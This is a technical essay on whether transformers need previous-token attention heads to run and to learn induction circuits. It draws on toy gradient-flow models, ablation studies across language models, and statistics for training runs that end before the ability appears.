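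In the fourth case the researcher removes $b$ for good, but the network has another part, $s$, that can do the same job. Although $s$ starts at exactly zero, it gets a small gradient at once because $a$ is 0.01. As $s$ grows, it lets $a$ grow too. Early in training $a \approx 0.01\cosh t$ and $s \approx 0.01\sinh t$, so after the first moments their product is about a quarter of what $ab$ would be at the same time in an ordinary run. The product grows like $e^{2t}$ at this stage, so making up the factor of 4 takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 \approx 0.69$, which delays the onset to 5.30.

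An exact formula for unequal factors gives the same figure. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, use the fact that gradient flow keeps the difference of squares $\delta = a^2 - s^2$ constant. For two single numbers with a target of 1, their equation reduces to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4u^2}\;(1-u)$$

where $u$ is now $as$ and $\delta$ is 0.0001. Integrating from 0 to 0.5 again yields 5.30.

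A researcher who studied only $b$ would conclude that $b$ brings the ability forward by 15% of the usual time and is otherwise dispensable. That is correct about $b$ but wrong about the role it fills, because a network with neither $b$ nor its substitute $s$ never learns anything. The size of the delay depends on how quickly $s$ can get started, so it doesn't measure how important the role is.

### Help that speeds up learning and leaves a gap

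Suppose something outside the network adds a constant 1 to $b$, so that the output is $a(b+1)$, and training brings this output to 1. Then $a$ gets a strong gradient from the beginning, and $a(b+1)$ passes 0.5 at $t = 0.58$. This is not yet the onset of the ability as defined for the other cases, because $ab$ alone is still far too small.

If the researcher withdraws the help at $t = 2$, the output falls from 0.97 to 0.20. By then $a$ has reached 0.76 and $b$ 0.27, which is large enough for each to make the other grow quickly, and $ab$ reaches 0.5 at $t = 2.53$. Without any help, $ab$ still reaches 0.5, but about two units later, so the help facilitated the ability but was not necessary for it.

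If the help stays until training converges, $a$ ends at 0.78 and $b$ at 0.28. Their product is 0.217, so the network fails when the researcher removes the help for the test. Training longer with the help in place would change neither number, because the error is already zero and so are both gradients. $b$ stops so low because Kunin and colleagues' constant, $(b+1)^2 - a^2$, stays at its initial value of 1.02, and only one pair of positive values satisfies both this and $a(b+1) = 1$.

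By the definitions in the previous section, the converged network functionally needs the help, even though the help only facilitated learning. The networks that came to depend on a positional bias in Yang and colleagues' experiments are a real example of this kind of dependence on a learning aid. In the model, the two helped runs are in almost the same state when the help ends, with $ab$ at 0.20 and 0.22. One succeeds because training continues afterwards, and the other would also succeed after about 0.5 more units of training.

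### Three factors and a much longer wait

In its simplest version, the three-vector model of Singh and colleagues has three plain numbers and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. When all three start at 0.01 they stay equal, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2(1-a^3)$$

The speed now depends on $a^2$ because each number's rate of change is scaled by two other small numbers instead of one. The product reaches 0.5 at $t \approx 99$.

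| Factors that the network has to learn | Onset | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 99.2 | long plateau, abrupt drop |
| $a$ and $b$, with $c$ fixed at 1 | 4.61 | shorter plateau, abrupt drop |
| $a$, with $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1 | 0.68 | smooth exponential decline |

Fixing one factor cuts the onset time by more than 95%, but the transition is still abrupt. The abruptness disappears only when a single factor remains. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference in plateau length to the shape of the loss near zero. Moving all the factors a distance $\varepsilon$ from zero in a helpful direction lowers the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ with two factors and $\varepsilon^3$ with three. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\varepsilon^3$ is a hundred times smaller than $\varepsilon^2$.

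Large effects on timing are therefore weak evidence of necessity. Starting with $c$ makes the ability appear about 20 times sooner, but a network without it can learn $c$ itself and eventually gains the ability. With a budget of 50 units, a researcher would see the ability appear in every run that started with $c$ and in no others.

### Four causes that produce the same delay

When an ability appears late under suppression, there are at least four possible explanations. The network may have lost something that only sped up learning. A substitute may have needed time to form. The network may have stopped learning the remaining parts until the suppression ended. Or the intervention may have damaged training in general, slowing all learning. The two-factor model can produce an onset of about 7.6 in each of these ways.

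| Cause | What happens in the model | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Lost facilitation | both numbers start at 0.0005 instead of 0.01 | 7.60 |
| Slow substitute | a replacement for $b$ starts at zero and takes steps 0.516 times as large | 7.61 |
| Halted learning | $b$'s output is zero until $t=3$ | 7.61 |
| General damage | all steps are 0.606 times as large | 7.60 |

The shape of the curve separates some of these. The product climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units of time in an ordinary run, about 3.1 with the slow substitute, and 3.6 under general damage. But halted learning and lost facilitation both leave the climb at 2.2. Two numbers that start at 0.0005 reach 0.01 at almost exactly $t = 3$, after which these two runs are practically identical and no measurement could tell them apart, even in a model without noise. Changing the length of the suppression does separate them. Holding $b$ at zero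 until $t = 5$ would move the onset to 9.61, whereas a poor start delays it by the same amount however long the researcher waits.

Real networks complicate this because the rest of the network usually keeps changing. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, withheld repeated passages from small language models, so that induction had little use, and then switched to a mixture that contained many. Without any wait, induction appeared about 506 steps after the switch. After a wait of 600 steps, it took 1,108, so withholding the passages delayed induction by about 1,200 steps in total. Dong found that during the wait, attention heads had specialized further in fixed patterns that suited the other text. A delay longer than the suppression suggests that the network learned something during the suppression that interfered with the later transition.

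An intervention that seems helpful can still do general damage. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment that gave extra weight to tokens that induction predicts. Doing this very early in training delayed induction heads or disrupted their learning altogether, while doing it somewhat later brought them forward from about step 7,000 to as early as step 5,000. Neither intervention removed anything from the network. Singh and colleagues likewise found that learning slowed severely when they forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, probably because some of those heads had other functions.

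A task can also become harder even when no part of the network is suppressed. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes or labels, the transition came later. Suppressing a part may cause this kind of delay if it changes what the network has to learn as well as what it can learn with.

### One induction head instead of eight

The clearest real case of facilitation comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained networks with one second-layer head active instead of eight. These networks went through their transitions later than the ordinary network did. Differences in starting point cannot explain the delay, because all of them started from the same random weights as the ordinary network.

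The seven silent heads were absent in both training and testing, so these runs belong in the $P(0,0)$ cell. The runs reached near-perfect training accuracy, so that cell counts as a success. Whichever seven heads are silenced, they facilitate learning in this setting but are not developmentally necessary.

The two-factor model shows why spare heads could have this effect. Replacing $b$ with the sum of eight numbers, each starting at 0.01, moves the onset from 4.61 to 1.21. The sum gives $a$ a stronger gradient, and $a$ in turn trains all eight numbers at once. The speedup in the transformer was much smaller, so the comparison supports only the direction of the effect.

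The experiment also shows that how quickly a head learns on its own is a poor guide to what it contributes alongside other heads. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and was also the first and strongest induction head in the ordinary network, which fits the idea that heads race to solve the task. But Head 1, the second to emerge in the ordinary network, was the third slowest on its own. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may help Head 1 form sooner. When they trained with Head 3 and one other head active, the loss curves came much closer to the ordinary network's, though the order of the transitions still didn't match.

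These runs do not test whether the network needs at least one second-layer head, because one was always active. They also left the first layer, including its previous-token heads, intact.

### "Never" usually means "not within the budget"

When a training run ends without the ability, papers often leave open whether the ability would have appeared later. In *Patterning*, for example, Wang and Murfet (2026) gave less weight to the tokens most closely tied to a small language model's induction circuit, and they summarise the result by saying this "delays or prevents" the circuit.

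In the two-factor model it is possible to prove that an ability will never appear. If $b$'s output is exactly zero and nothing can replace it, $a$ has no gradient and stays where it is for ever. The slightest leak changes this. Suppose the suppression lets through 1% of the output, so that the network produces $0.01ab$. The onset, when $ab$ reaches 0.5 and the output is still only 0.005, then comes at

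$$t = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.01}\ln\frac{0.005\,(1-10^{-6})}{10^{-6}\,(1-0.005)} \approx 426$$

which is more than 90 times the ordinary onset. If the researcher leaves the suppression on for the test, the output doesn't reach 0.5 until $t \approx 691$. A researcher with a budget of 100 would report that suppression prevents the ability, and so would one with a budget of 400. Large networks have many indirect routes by which a little information can get past a suppressed head, so a proof of the first kind is rarely available for them.

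In grokking experiments, the number of networks that make the transition can depend heavily on when training stops. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) describes 16 networks in each of three settings, trained for up to 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. All 16 made the transition in one setting, 11 did in another, and none did in the third. The 11 transitions fell between epochs 28,861 and 37,838, so if training had stopped at epoch 28,000, the two harder settings would have looked alike, with no transitions in either. The five remaining networks in the middle setting and all 16 in the hardest may have been stuck, or they may have been slow and needed more training.

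If a transition still hasn't happened after a longer run, that result may hold only for the data mixture and weights used. After withholding repeated passages for 3,600 steps, Dong trained for a further 4,400 with the passages present and saw no induction. The score was not rising even slowly, so Dong argues that the networks were failing to learn induction rather than learning it slowly. Yet the same networks learned induction when Dong raised the share of repeated passages above about 70%. They also learned it in six of six cases after Dong reset the weights that determine where the heads attend, but in none of six after Dong reset the weights that determine what the heads copy.

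A claim that a transition was prevented, rather than delayed, is strongest when there is an argument that the remaining parts receive no gradient. Failing that, the training budget should be many times longer than the usual onset. A researcher who has neither should at least report the usual onset beside the budget so that readers can compare the two.

### How to count runs that end too soon

Statisticians call an unfinished run right-censored. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) treats the time limit on an unfinished program as a lower bound on the time the program would have needed. Likewise, if a training run stops at step $B$ without an onset, $B$ is a lower bound on its onset time. Leaving the run out, or entering $B$ as its onset, makes onsets look earlier than they are. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) makes the same point about program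 runtimes. The bias is worst under suppression, which produces more unfinished runs than ordinary training does.

In the middle grokking setting, the 11 networks that made the transition did so at epoch 33,765 on average. Counting the other five at 40,000, the end of the training window, raises the average to about 35,700, which is still only a lower limit on the mean transition time. This figure is properly called a restricted mean, the average time spent without the ability inside the window. In the hardest setting the restricted mean is 40,000, which is entirely determined by the researchers' choice of budget. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) likewise notes that if no run in a group finishes, a ratio to that group's restricted mean is a comparison with the length of the window.

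The median is less affected by unfinished runs. It is the middle value when all the runs are ranked with the unfinished ones last. If all runs have the same budget and more than half finish, the median doesn't depend on how late the others would have finished, but it is unknown if fewer than half finish. Dong tested this method by doubling the budget for every group with unfinished runs. The medians that included unfinished runs were exactly right in all three cases, while the medians of finished runs alone had been 15–19% too low.

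When runs have different budgets, the Kaplan–Meier estimator makes use of each one for as long as it lasted. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logic problems. At each time $t_i$ when an onset occurs, let $n_i$ be the number of runs still under observation without the ability just before, and $d_i$ the number in which it appears. The estimated share of runs still without the ability at time $t$ is

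$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Of four runs, two have their onsets at steps 10,000 and 30,000, and two stop without an onset at steps 20,000 and 40,000. After the first onset, the estimated share of networks still without the ability is 3/4. At step 30,000 only two runs are left and one has its onset, so the estimate falls to 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. Someone who dropped the unfinished runs would conclude that every network has the ability by step 30,000. The estimator assumes that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to their prospects. This holds if every run is stopped after a number of steps fixed in advance, but not if a researcher ends the runs that look hopeless.

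Onsets can also come too early to measure. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a run that has already reached the required level at its first evaluation as giving an upper bound on the onset, just as it treats an unfinished run as giving a lower bound. This upper bound matters when a researcher supplies a part and the ability forms almost at once.

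In a single pair of runs, if the ordinary network's onset is at $t = 4.61$ and the suppressed network has none by $t = 6$, the delay is more than 1.39. If neither network has an onset by then, the pair doesn't show which would have come first.

One pair of runs is seldom enough, because onset times vary between networks that differ only in their random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that networks with different seeds learned the parts of the same task in different orders and at different times. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that tiny numerical differences could determine whether a small network made the transition when the task was near the limit of what it could learn. It recommends reporting the share of successful runs over many seeds and using the same seeds for the runs being compared. With three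 seeds, resampling to estimate the uncertainty can produce only ten different combinations. A delay in three suppressed runs is therefore weak evidence unless it is large compared with the ordinary variation between seeds.

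## Are previous-token heads needed to run the induction circuit?

Of the three kinds of need, functional necessity is the easiest to test because ablation requires no retraining. For previous-token heads, the answer depends heavily on how many the researcher removes at once.

### Where to attend and what to copy

The most detailed ablations come from the small image-labelling network of Singh and colleagues. It receives two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. Each sequence uses two of five possible labels. The intact network is right 99.99% of the time.

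A first-layer head can affect the answer by sending its output directly to the final logits, by changing where the second-layer heads attend, or by changing the values they copy. When Singh and colleagues cut only the direct route for all eight first-layer heads, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. Almost everything the first layer contributes therefore passes through the second.

To separate the other two routes, they combined the pattern-preserving ablation with a value-preserving one. Both set the chosen first-layer heads to zero. The pattern-preserving ablation restores the second layer's attention patterns from a normal pass, so any loss of accuracy must come from the values. The value-preserving ablation restores the second layer's values instead and lets its attention patterns change.

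| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with later patterns preserved | Accuracy with later values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

Removing the three previous-token heads lowers accuracy by 30 points if the attention patterns are free to change, but does almost no harm if the induction heads still attend to the right place. So the previous-token heads matter because they affect where later heads attend, as the standard account of the circuit predicts.

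The other five heads, by contrast, hardly affect where the induction heads attend, but the network needs them to copy the label correctly. In the standard account, an induction head can read a token's identity directly from the residual stream without their help. A network may therefore need its first layer for more than the previous-token role, and removing the whole layer would not distinguish the two needs.

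### Two levels of guessing

This task has two levels of chance accuracy. A network that chooses randomly among all five labels is right 20% of the time. A network that chooses randomly between the two labels in the sequence, without identifying which one goes with the final image, is right 50% of the time. Early in training, before any induction circuit has formed, the network's accuracy plateaus at this second level.

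The 69.87% is well above both. If the damaged network knew the answer on a share $p$ of sequences and guessed between the two labels on the rest, then

$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = 0.6987$$

and $p$ is about 0.40. By this reckoning, the network can still match the image to its label in two sequences out of five.

Some other head must be linking each label to the image before it, because the labels are random and a second-layer head could not otherwise do better than 50%. The five remaining heads probably do this to some extent, even though none of them is a previous-token head. The first label is at position 2, where a head can attend only to positions 1 and 2, so even a head with no preference for the previous token would put a good deal of attention on position 1.

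Whether the three heads are functionally necessary depends on the performance level $c$ that counts as having the ability. They are necessary as a set at $c = 95\%$ but not at $c = 60\%$. It would be more informative to say that, without them, the network loses about 60% of its advantage over guessing between the two labels.

With the other five heads removed and the patterns preserved, accuracy is 34.27%, which is below 50%. The induction heads still attend to the right label, so the network is probably misreading it and often outputting a label that is not in the sequence. That makes 20% a more useful comparison than 50%. Accuracy in the last row is only 11%. A network that had merely lost the information would guess and score about 20%, so this ablation must also have caused systematic errors. This is a common risk of setting many heads to zero, because the later layers then receive inputs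 unlike any in training.

Removing more heads sometimes does less harm. With patterns preserved, accuracy is 34.27% without the five other heads but 55% without all eight. The previous-token heads apparently write something that interferes with copying once the other heads are gone. Singh and colleagues similarly found that when only one induction head was left active, removing the previous-token heads, again with patterns preserved, sometimes improved its accuracy.

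### Removing one head, or keeping only one

Singh and colleagues also removed first-layer heads one at a time, leaving a single second-layer head active and preserving its values. Only removing Head 2 had a strong effect. One would conclude from this test alone that Heads 1 and 5 do little.

They then did the reverse and removed every first-layer head except one. With only first-layer Head 2 and second-layer Head 3 active, the network still reached 90%. Heads 1 and 5 also turned out to be useful:

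| Only first-layer head kept | Second-layer heads that it brings above 50% |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

This wiring is many-to-many. Second-layer Head 3, the strongest induction head, can get its marks from any of the three previous-token heads, and first-layer Head 2 can supply three induction heads. Removing first-layer Head 1 has little effect on second-layer Head 3 because it has two other sources.

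The induction heads overlap in the same way, so removing any one of them has little effect. Even the weaker heads partly work alone. The network scores 75% with only second-layer Head 2 active and about 65% with only Head 5.

Removing one head measures what the network loses while all the others are working, whereas keeping only one measures what that head can do without the others. That may be more than it contributes in the intact network. Singh and colleagues also made the second test easier by restoring the second layer's values from an intact pass. The 90% result shows that one previous-token head is enough to direct attention fairly well, but not that it could replace the whole first layer.

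Singh and colleagues also tried to infer the connections between heads from the weights, by measuring how well the subspace one head writes to lines up with the subspace another reads from. This measure picked out the main connections, such as those from first-layer Head 2, but it was much noisier than the ablations.

### Pretrained language models

A two-layer network trained on one task might depend on previous-token heads more than a language model does. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that some heads that pass the behavioural test for induction may match a longer prefix. They might match an earlier X A when the current text ends in X A, which requires heads that attend further back than one token. Ablating previous-token heads in larger models is one way to check whether induction there relies on them.

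In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) set all the selected previous-token heads to zero together in three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token. The selected heads attended at least 100 times as strongly to the previous token as to a typical other position. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair A B among filler tokens and ended in a second A. The model was correct if it ranked B as the most likely next token.

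| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% (8 heads) | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% (9 heads) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.30% (8 heads) | 1.30% |

The effect is in the direction the standard account predicts in all three models, but the starting accuracies are very low. Pythia 1B was right on 81 of the 2,000 sequences and OLMo 1B on 20. Both are still far above chance, because guessing among the 9,900 tokens that could serve as B would give about 0.2 correct answers. The sequences are probably hard because the pair A B occurs only once before the test, so nothing else in the text suggests that it will repeat.

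Accuracy could fall to 0% even if the weakened circuit still raises the logit of B, because accuracy was low to begin with. B counts as correct only when its logit is the highest in the vocabulary. If it is only narrowly the highest, and only in a few per cent of cases, a modest drop in its logit is enough to make them all incorrect. A measure such as the change in B's logit would distinguish a weakened circuit from a disabled one, but Xu reports the previous-token ablations only as accuracies.

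A more serious problem is that all three random-control figures for the previous-token heads are identical to the control figures Xu reports for removing the models' induction heads. Each control is meant to remove the same number of heads as the test, from the same layers, but the models have only three or four induction heads, mostly in different layers from the previous-token heads. Properly matched controls would be very unlikely to give the same three results to two decimal places, so the previous-token heads probably never had controls of their own.

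Removing random heads can also have large effects. In OLMoE, it cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, compared with 0.30% after removing the previous-token heads. Results varied even more in Pythia 1B, where Xu tested random sets matched to a larger group of 11 induction heads. Removing one set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and removing each of eight others left it between 0.65% and 28.30%. Some heads in the intact model evidently suppress the correct answer, and a single random set is weak evidence of what removing eight arbitrary heads would do.

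In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some heads belong to both the previous-token set and the induction set, so removing the first set also removes part of the second. Pythia 1B has no such overlap, which makes it the cleanest of the three cases despite its erratic controls. The results are consistent with larger models needing the previous-token role, but I would not treat them as strong evidence without matched controls from many random sets.

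Removing individual previous-token heads again has little effect. Xu removed three of them, one at a time, from a 124-million-parameter model with a starting accuracy of 16.1%, and each removal lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by between 5 and 10 points.

### A head worth 2% or 59%

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used a measure that could fall much further. Wang gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and subtracted the loss on the copy from the loss on the original. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, this gain from repetition was 12.4 nats. Wang replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, so that later layers would still receive roughly their usual input.

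By Wang's analysis of the weights, one previous-token head in layer 4 feeds every one of GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads more strongly than any other head does. Removing it destroyed only 1.9% of the gain. The same analysis grouped it with the five induction heads and 24 other heads, and Wang removed parts of this group in turn:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Share of the gain destroyed |
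|---|---|
| The previous-token head | 1.9% |
| The 24 other heads | 13.5% |
| The previous-token head and the 24 others | 72.9% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Removing the previous-token head and the 24 others together destroyed 72.9% of the gain, compared with about 15% if their separate effects had added up. Removing the previous-token head destroys 1.9 percentage points of the gain when the other 24 are present and 59.4 points when they are already gone. Ablating that head alone would therefore miss nearly all of its importance.

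Wang did not establish what the 24 heads do. Some may also pass on the previous token's identity. Others may support a different mechanism, such as the one in GPT-2 that fetches the position of an earlier copy of the current token and moves it forward by one. The result shows that the network can replace this head, but it doesn't show whether the network can replace the role of passing on the previous token's identity.

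### When the strongest induction heads are gone

Wang also removed the five strongest induction heads from six models. The share of the gain this destroyed varied widely, from 3.6% in GPT-2 large and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium to 41.3% in Pythia-2.8B, 60.0% in Pythia-160m, 60.8% in GPT-2 small and 63.7% in GPT-Neo. The GPT-Neo figure deserves little weight because removing random sets of 32 heads from that model destroyed at least 63.5% of its gain.

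GPT-2 medium can copy without its five best induction heads, but not well without the 47-head group to which they belong. Removing that group destroyed 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for random sets of the same size. Wang attributes the small effect of removing the five heads to compensation by the others. The effect may also be small partly because larger models have more induction heads, so the top five make up a smaller share. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, five times as many as GPT-2 small.

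The number of heads researchers must remove does not depend on model size alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on a test of recognising patterns from ten examples, while removing more than three disabled the ability. In Xu's test, removing two heads brought OLMo 1B down to 0.05%, but Pythia 1B reached zero only after 11 were removed.

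When a network keeps working after it loses a head, other heads may have been doing the same job all along (overdetermination), or they may do more of it once the first head is gone (preemption). Neither involves learning, because the weights stay fixed. Under preemption, later heads behave differently because the residual stream they read from has changed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example of heads that matter mainly after others are removed. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three heads do most of the name copying, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. When heads were ranked by the damage from removing each one alone, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the three main heads were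 removed and the remaining heads were ranked by how much their importance had increased, this rose to 94%.

Some apparent repair may occur without any head taking over the job of the removed heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads already counteract the main heads in the intact network. Removing the main heads also weakens this opposition, so the output falls by less than expected.

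If the network keeps the ability without the head, the head was not functionally necessary, whichever explanation is correct. But the explanation matters for predicting what would happen if the head were suppressed during training. A true backup shows that another head can fill the role, whereas a weakened opponent does not.

### The role in ordinary attention

Each ablation tests a single trained network, so no ablation can show that every possible network needs the previous-token role. A mathematical argument comes closer. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that to solve the task, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Size here is the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. A two-layer transformer needs a size that grows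 only with the logarithm of the length.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate:

1. Alice has a list of $k$ random bits, and Bob has a number $i$. Bob must find out Alice's $i$-th bit from one message that she sends without knowing $i$. Whatever method they use, the message has to be at least $k$ bits long.
2. They build a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a token chosen by Bob. Bob's token is a question mark before bit $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The sequence ends in another question mark, so induction has to output bit $i$.
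3. In a single attention layer, each key and value depends only on the token at its own position. The head's weighted average therefore splits into a part that Alice can compute from her bits and a part that Bob can compute from his tokens.
4. Alice sends her part for every head. The length of this message is proportional to the size of the transformer, and Bob can use it to work out the answer.
5. The size must therefore be at least proportional to $k$, and so to the length of the sequence.

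Step 3 fails with two layers, because a previous-token head in the first layer can copy Bob's token into the position of Alice's bit.

The theorem does not obviously rule out induction in a single layer as wide as GPT-2 small's. Such a layer, with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, has a size of about 147,000, compared with GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens, although the bound has an unspecified constant. The proof also requires only that information can move between positions before the matching step, not that a previous-token head moves it. The case that ordinary networks need this earlier step rests on the theorem together with the ablations and the repeated failure of one-layer models to learn induction.

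Changing the attention computation can remove the need for the head altogether. Olsson and colleagues did this by mixing each key with the previous token's key. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, apply the same idea to keys and values, with four learned numbers per head:

$$\hat k_i = \alpha_1 k_i + \alpha_2 k_{i-1}, \qquad \hat v_i = \beta_1 v_i + \beta_2 v_{i-1}$$

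Suppose $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ are 1 and the other two are 0. In the sequence A B C A, position 2 then has the key of A and the value of B. When a query for A matches this position, the head reads B, so one head in one layer can carry out induction. In experiments on random sequences, one-layer networks with this change learned the task perfectly, while ordinary one-layer networks with nearly the same number of parameters had great difficulty.

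These networks have no earlier layer that could contain a previous-token head. They still need the previous token's identity, but a fixed part of the architecture supplies it, so they don't need the head.

A built-in component can also take over the copying half of the circuit. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate component for copying from the context. On repeated sequences of 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads in the rest of the network, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

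## Are previous-token heads needed to learn the induction circuit?

Trained networks lose much of their induction when a researcher removes enough previous-token heads, but this doesn't show whether they need those heads to learn the circuit. To find out, a researcher would have to train a network in which nothing can perform the previous-token role, supply that role at test time, and check whether the rest of the circuit had formed.

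In most training experiments on this circuit, researchers supply all or part of the previous-token head's role from the first step, rather than blocking it, and watch whether the rest of the circuit forms sooner. This tests whether the supplied part is a bottleneck, but not whether the network needs it.

### Building the previous token into the keys

Olsson and colleagues changed the attention computation so that any head can look one token back without help from an earlier layer. In this "smeared key" architecture, each head learns one extra number $a$, and the key at position $j$ becomes

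$$\hat k_j = \lambda\, k_j + (1-\lambda)\, k_{j-1}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma(a)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps $a$ to a value between 0 and 1, so training sets how much of the previous key is mixed into each key. The first token's key is unchanged.

In the sequence X A B C A, suppose the query for A scores $s$ against the key of A and zero against all other keys. After blending, each A scores $\lambda s$ and B scores $(1-\lambda)s$, so after the softmax B gets $e^{(1-2\lambda)s}$ times as much attention as either A. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s = 5$, this is about 55 times. The value at B's position is still B's own, so the head copies B using one layer instead of two.

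Ordinary one-layer models never gain much from context, but one-layer models with smeared keys do. Two-layer models gain from context even without smeared keys, but smeared keys make this start earlier. Olsson and colleagues present smeared-key models with only one or two layers, and rate the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

The one-layer comparison is between $P(0,0)$ and $P(1,1)$, so it can't distinguish needing previous-token information to run the induction circuit from needing it to learn the circuit. Like the KV shifting attention result, it shows that something must supply this information, but that it doesn't have to be a previous-token head.

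The two-layer comparison is more informative about learning, because both versions end up with the ability. If the smeared version develops it first, acquiring the previous-token role was probably part of what delayed the ordinary version. By the definitions used here, this would be facilitation by an easier form of the role. However, a head with blended keys can also respond to combinations of two neighbouring tokens, which is useful for more than induction, and this extra flexibility may explain some of the head start. A model that blended each key with the one two places back would have similar flexibility without the previous-token role, but Olsson and colleagues don't report one.

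### Supplying the circuit one piece at a time

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit more finely and clamp chosen pieces of it to their ideal behaviour throughout training. They use the image-labelling task described earlier, with sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, and concentrate on the circuit that runs through second-layer Head 3, the network's strongest induction head. They distinguish five steps and group them into three subcircuits:

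| Step | What has to happen | Subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first-layer head attends to the previous token | First layer |
| 2 | The head copies that token's identity into the current position | First layer |
| 3 | The second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right subspaces | Matching (queries and keys), copying (values) |
| 4 | The second-layer head matches the query to the right key | Matching |
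| 5 | The second-layer head copies the attended label to the output | Copying |

Steps 1 and 2 together are what a previous-token head does. The runs differ in which steps the researchers supplied from the start:

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Abrupt transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1, in one head | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same abrupt transition |
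| Steps 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | Sharper transition lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Small plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 |
| Steps 1 and 2, and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

These figures measure how long the transition lasts, not when it starts. They appear to be in training sequences rather than weight updates, because an ordinary run uses about a million sequences in batches of 32. If so, supplying the first layer shortens the transition from about 6,250 updates to about 2,300.

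The second row bears most directly on previous-token heads. Singh and colleagues made first-layer Head 2 put all its attention on the previous token from the start, and the loss curve hardly changed. Doing the same to other heads, or to several at once, moved the transition slightly earlier or later. The imposed pattern is probably a good substitute for the learned one. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a similar substitution in trained two-layer language models, where exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head.

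In the model with three scalars, fixing any one of them cut the onset time by more than 95%. Attention to the previous token clearly doesn't behave like one of those scalars. Waiting for a head to attend to the previous token accounted for only a small part of the transition's delay in this network.

### What the first-layer clamp adds, and what it makes easier

Supplying Step 2 as well has a much larger effect, but Singh and colleagues' method also simplified the task. They ran the network twice on each sequence. In the first pass, they replaced the second layer's input with the output of ideal previous-token heads, so that A 0 B 1 A became A A 0 B A. Each label became the image before it, and the final image stayed the same because it serves as the query. In the second pass, they gave the second layer the original sequence but imposed the attention patterns from the first pass, so that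 the head copied labels rather than images.

In an ordinary network, the token's own identity and the previous token's identity are added together in one residual stream, and the second layer has to learn to tell them apart. The two passes keep them separate. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task a bit easier, and they use the clamp mainly to show that an abrupt transition still remains. Because some of the drop from 200,000 to 75,000 comes from the cleaner signal, it is an upper estimate of how much ready-made previous-token heads would shorten training.

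The first layer is also the only one of the three subcircuits that no run isolates. Singh and colleagues watched copying and matching each form alone, but they don't report a run with both supplied and only the first layer left to learn. They infer that the first layer is a distinct slow part because the loss still plateaus when copying is supplied, and supplying the first layer as well largely removes the plateau. These runs therefore don't show how quickly a previous-token head would form if everything downstream of it already worked.

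Learning slowed severely when Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, probably because this took some of those heads away from copying. The slowdown therefore shouldn't count as evidence against the previous-token role. Likewise, not every delay under suppression is evidence for it.

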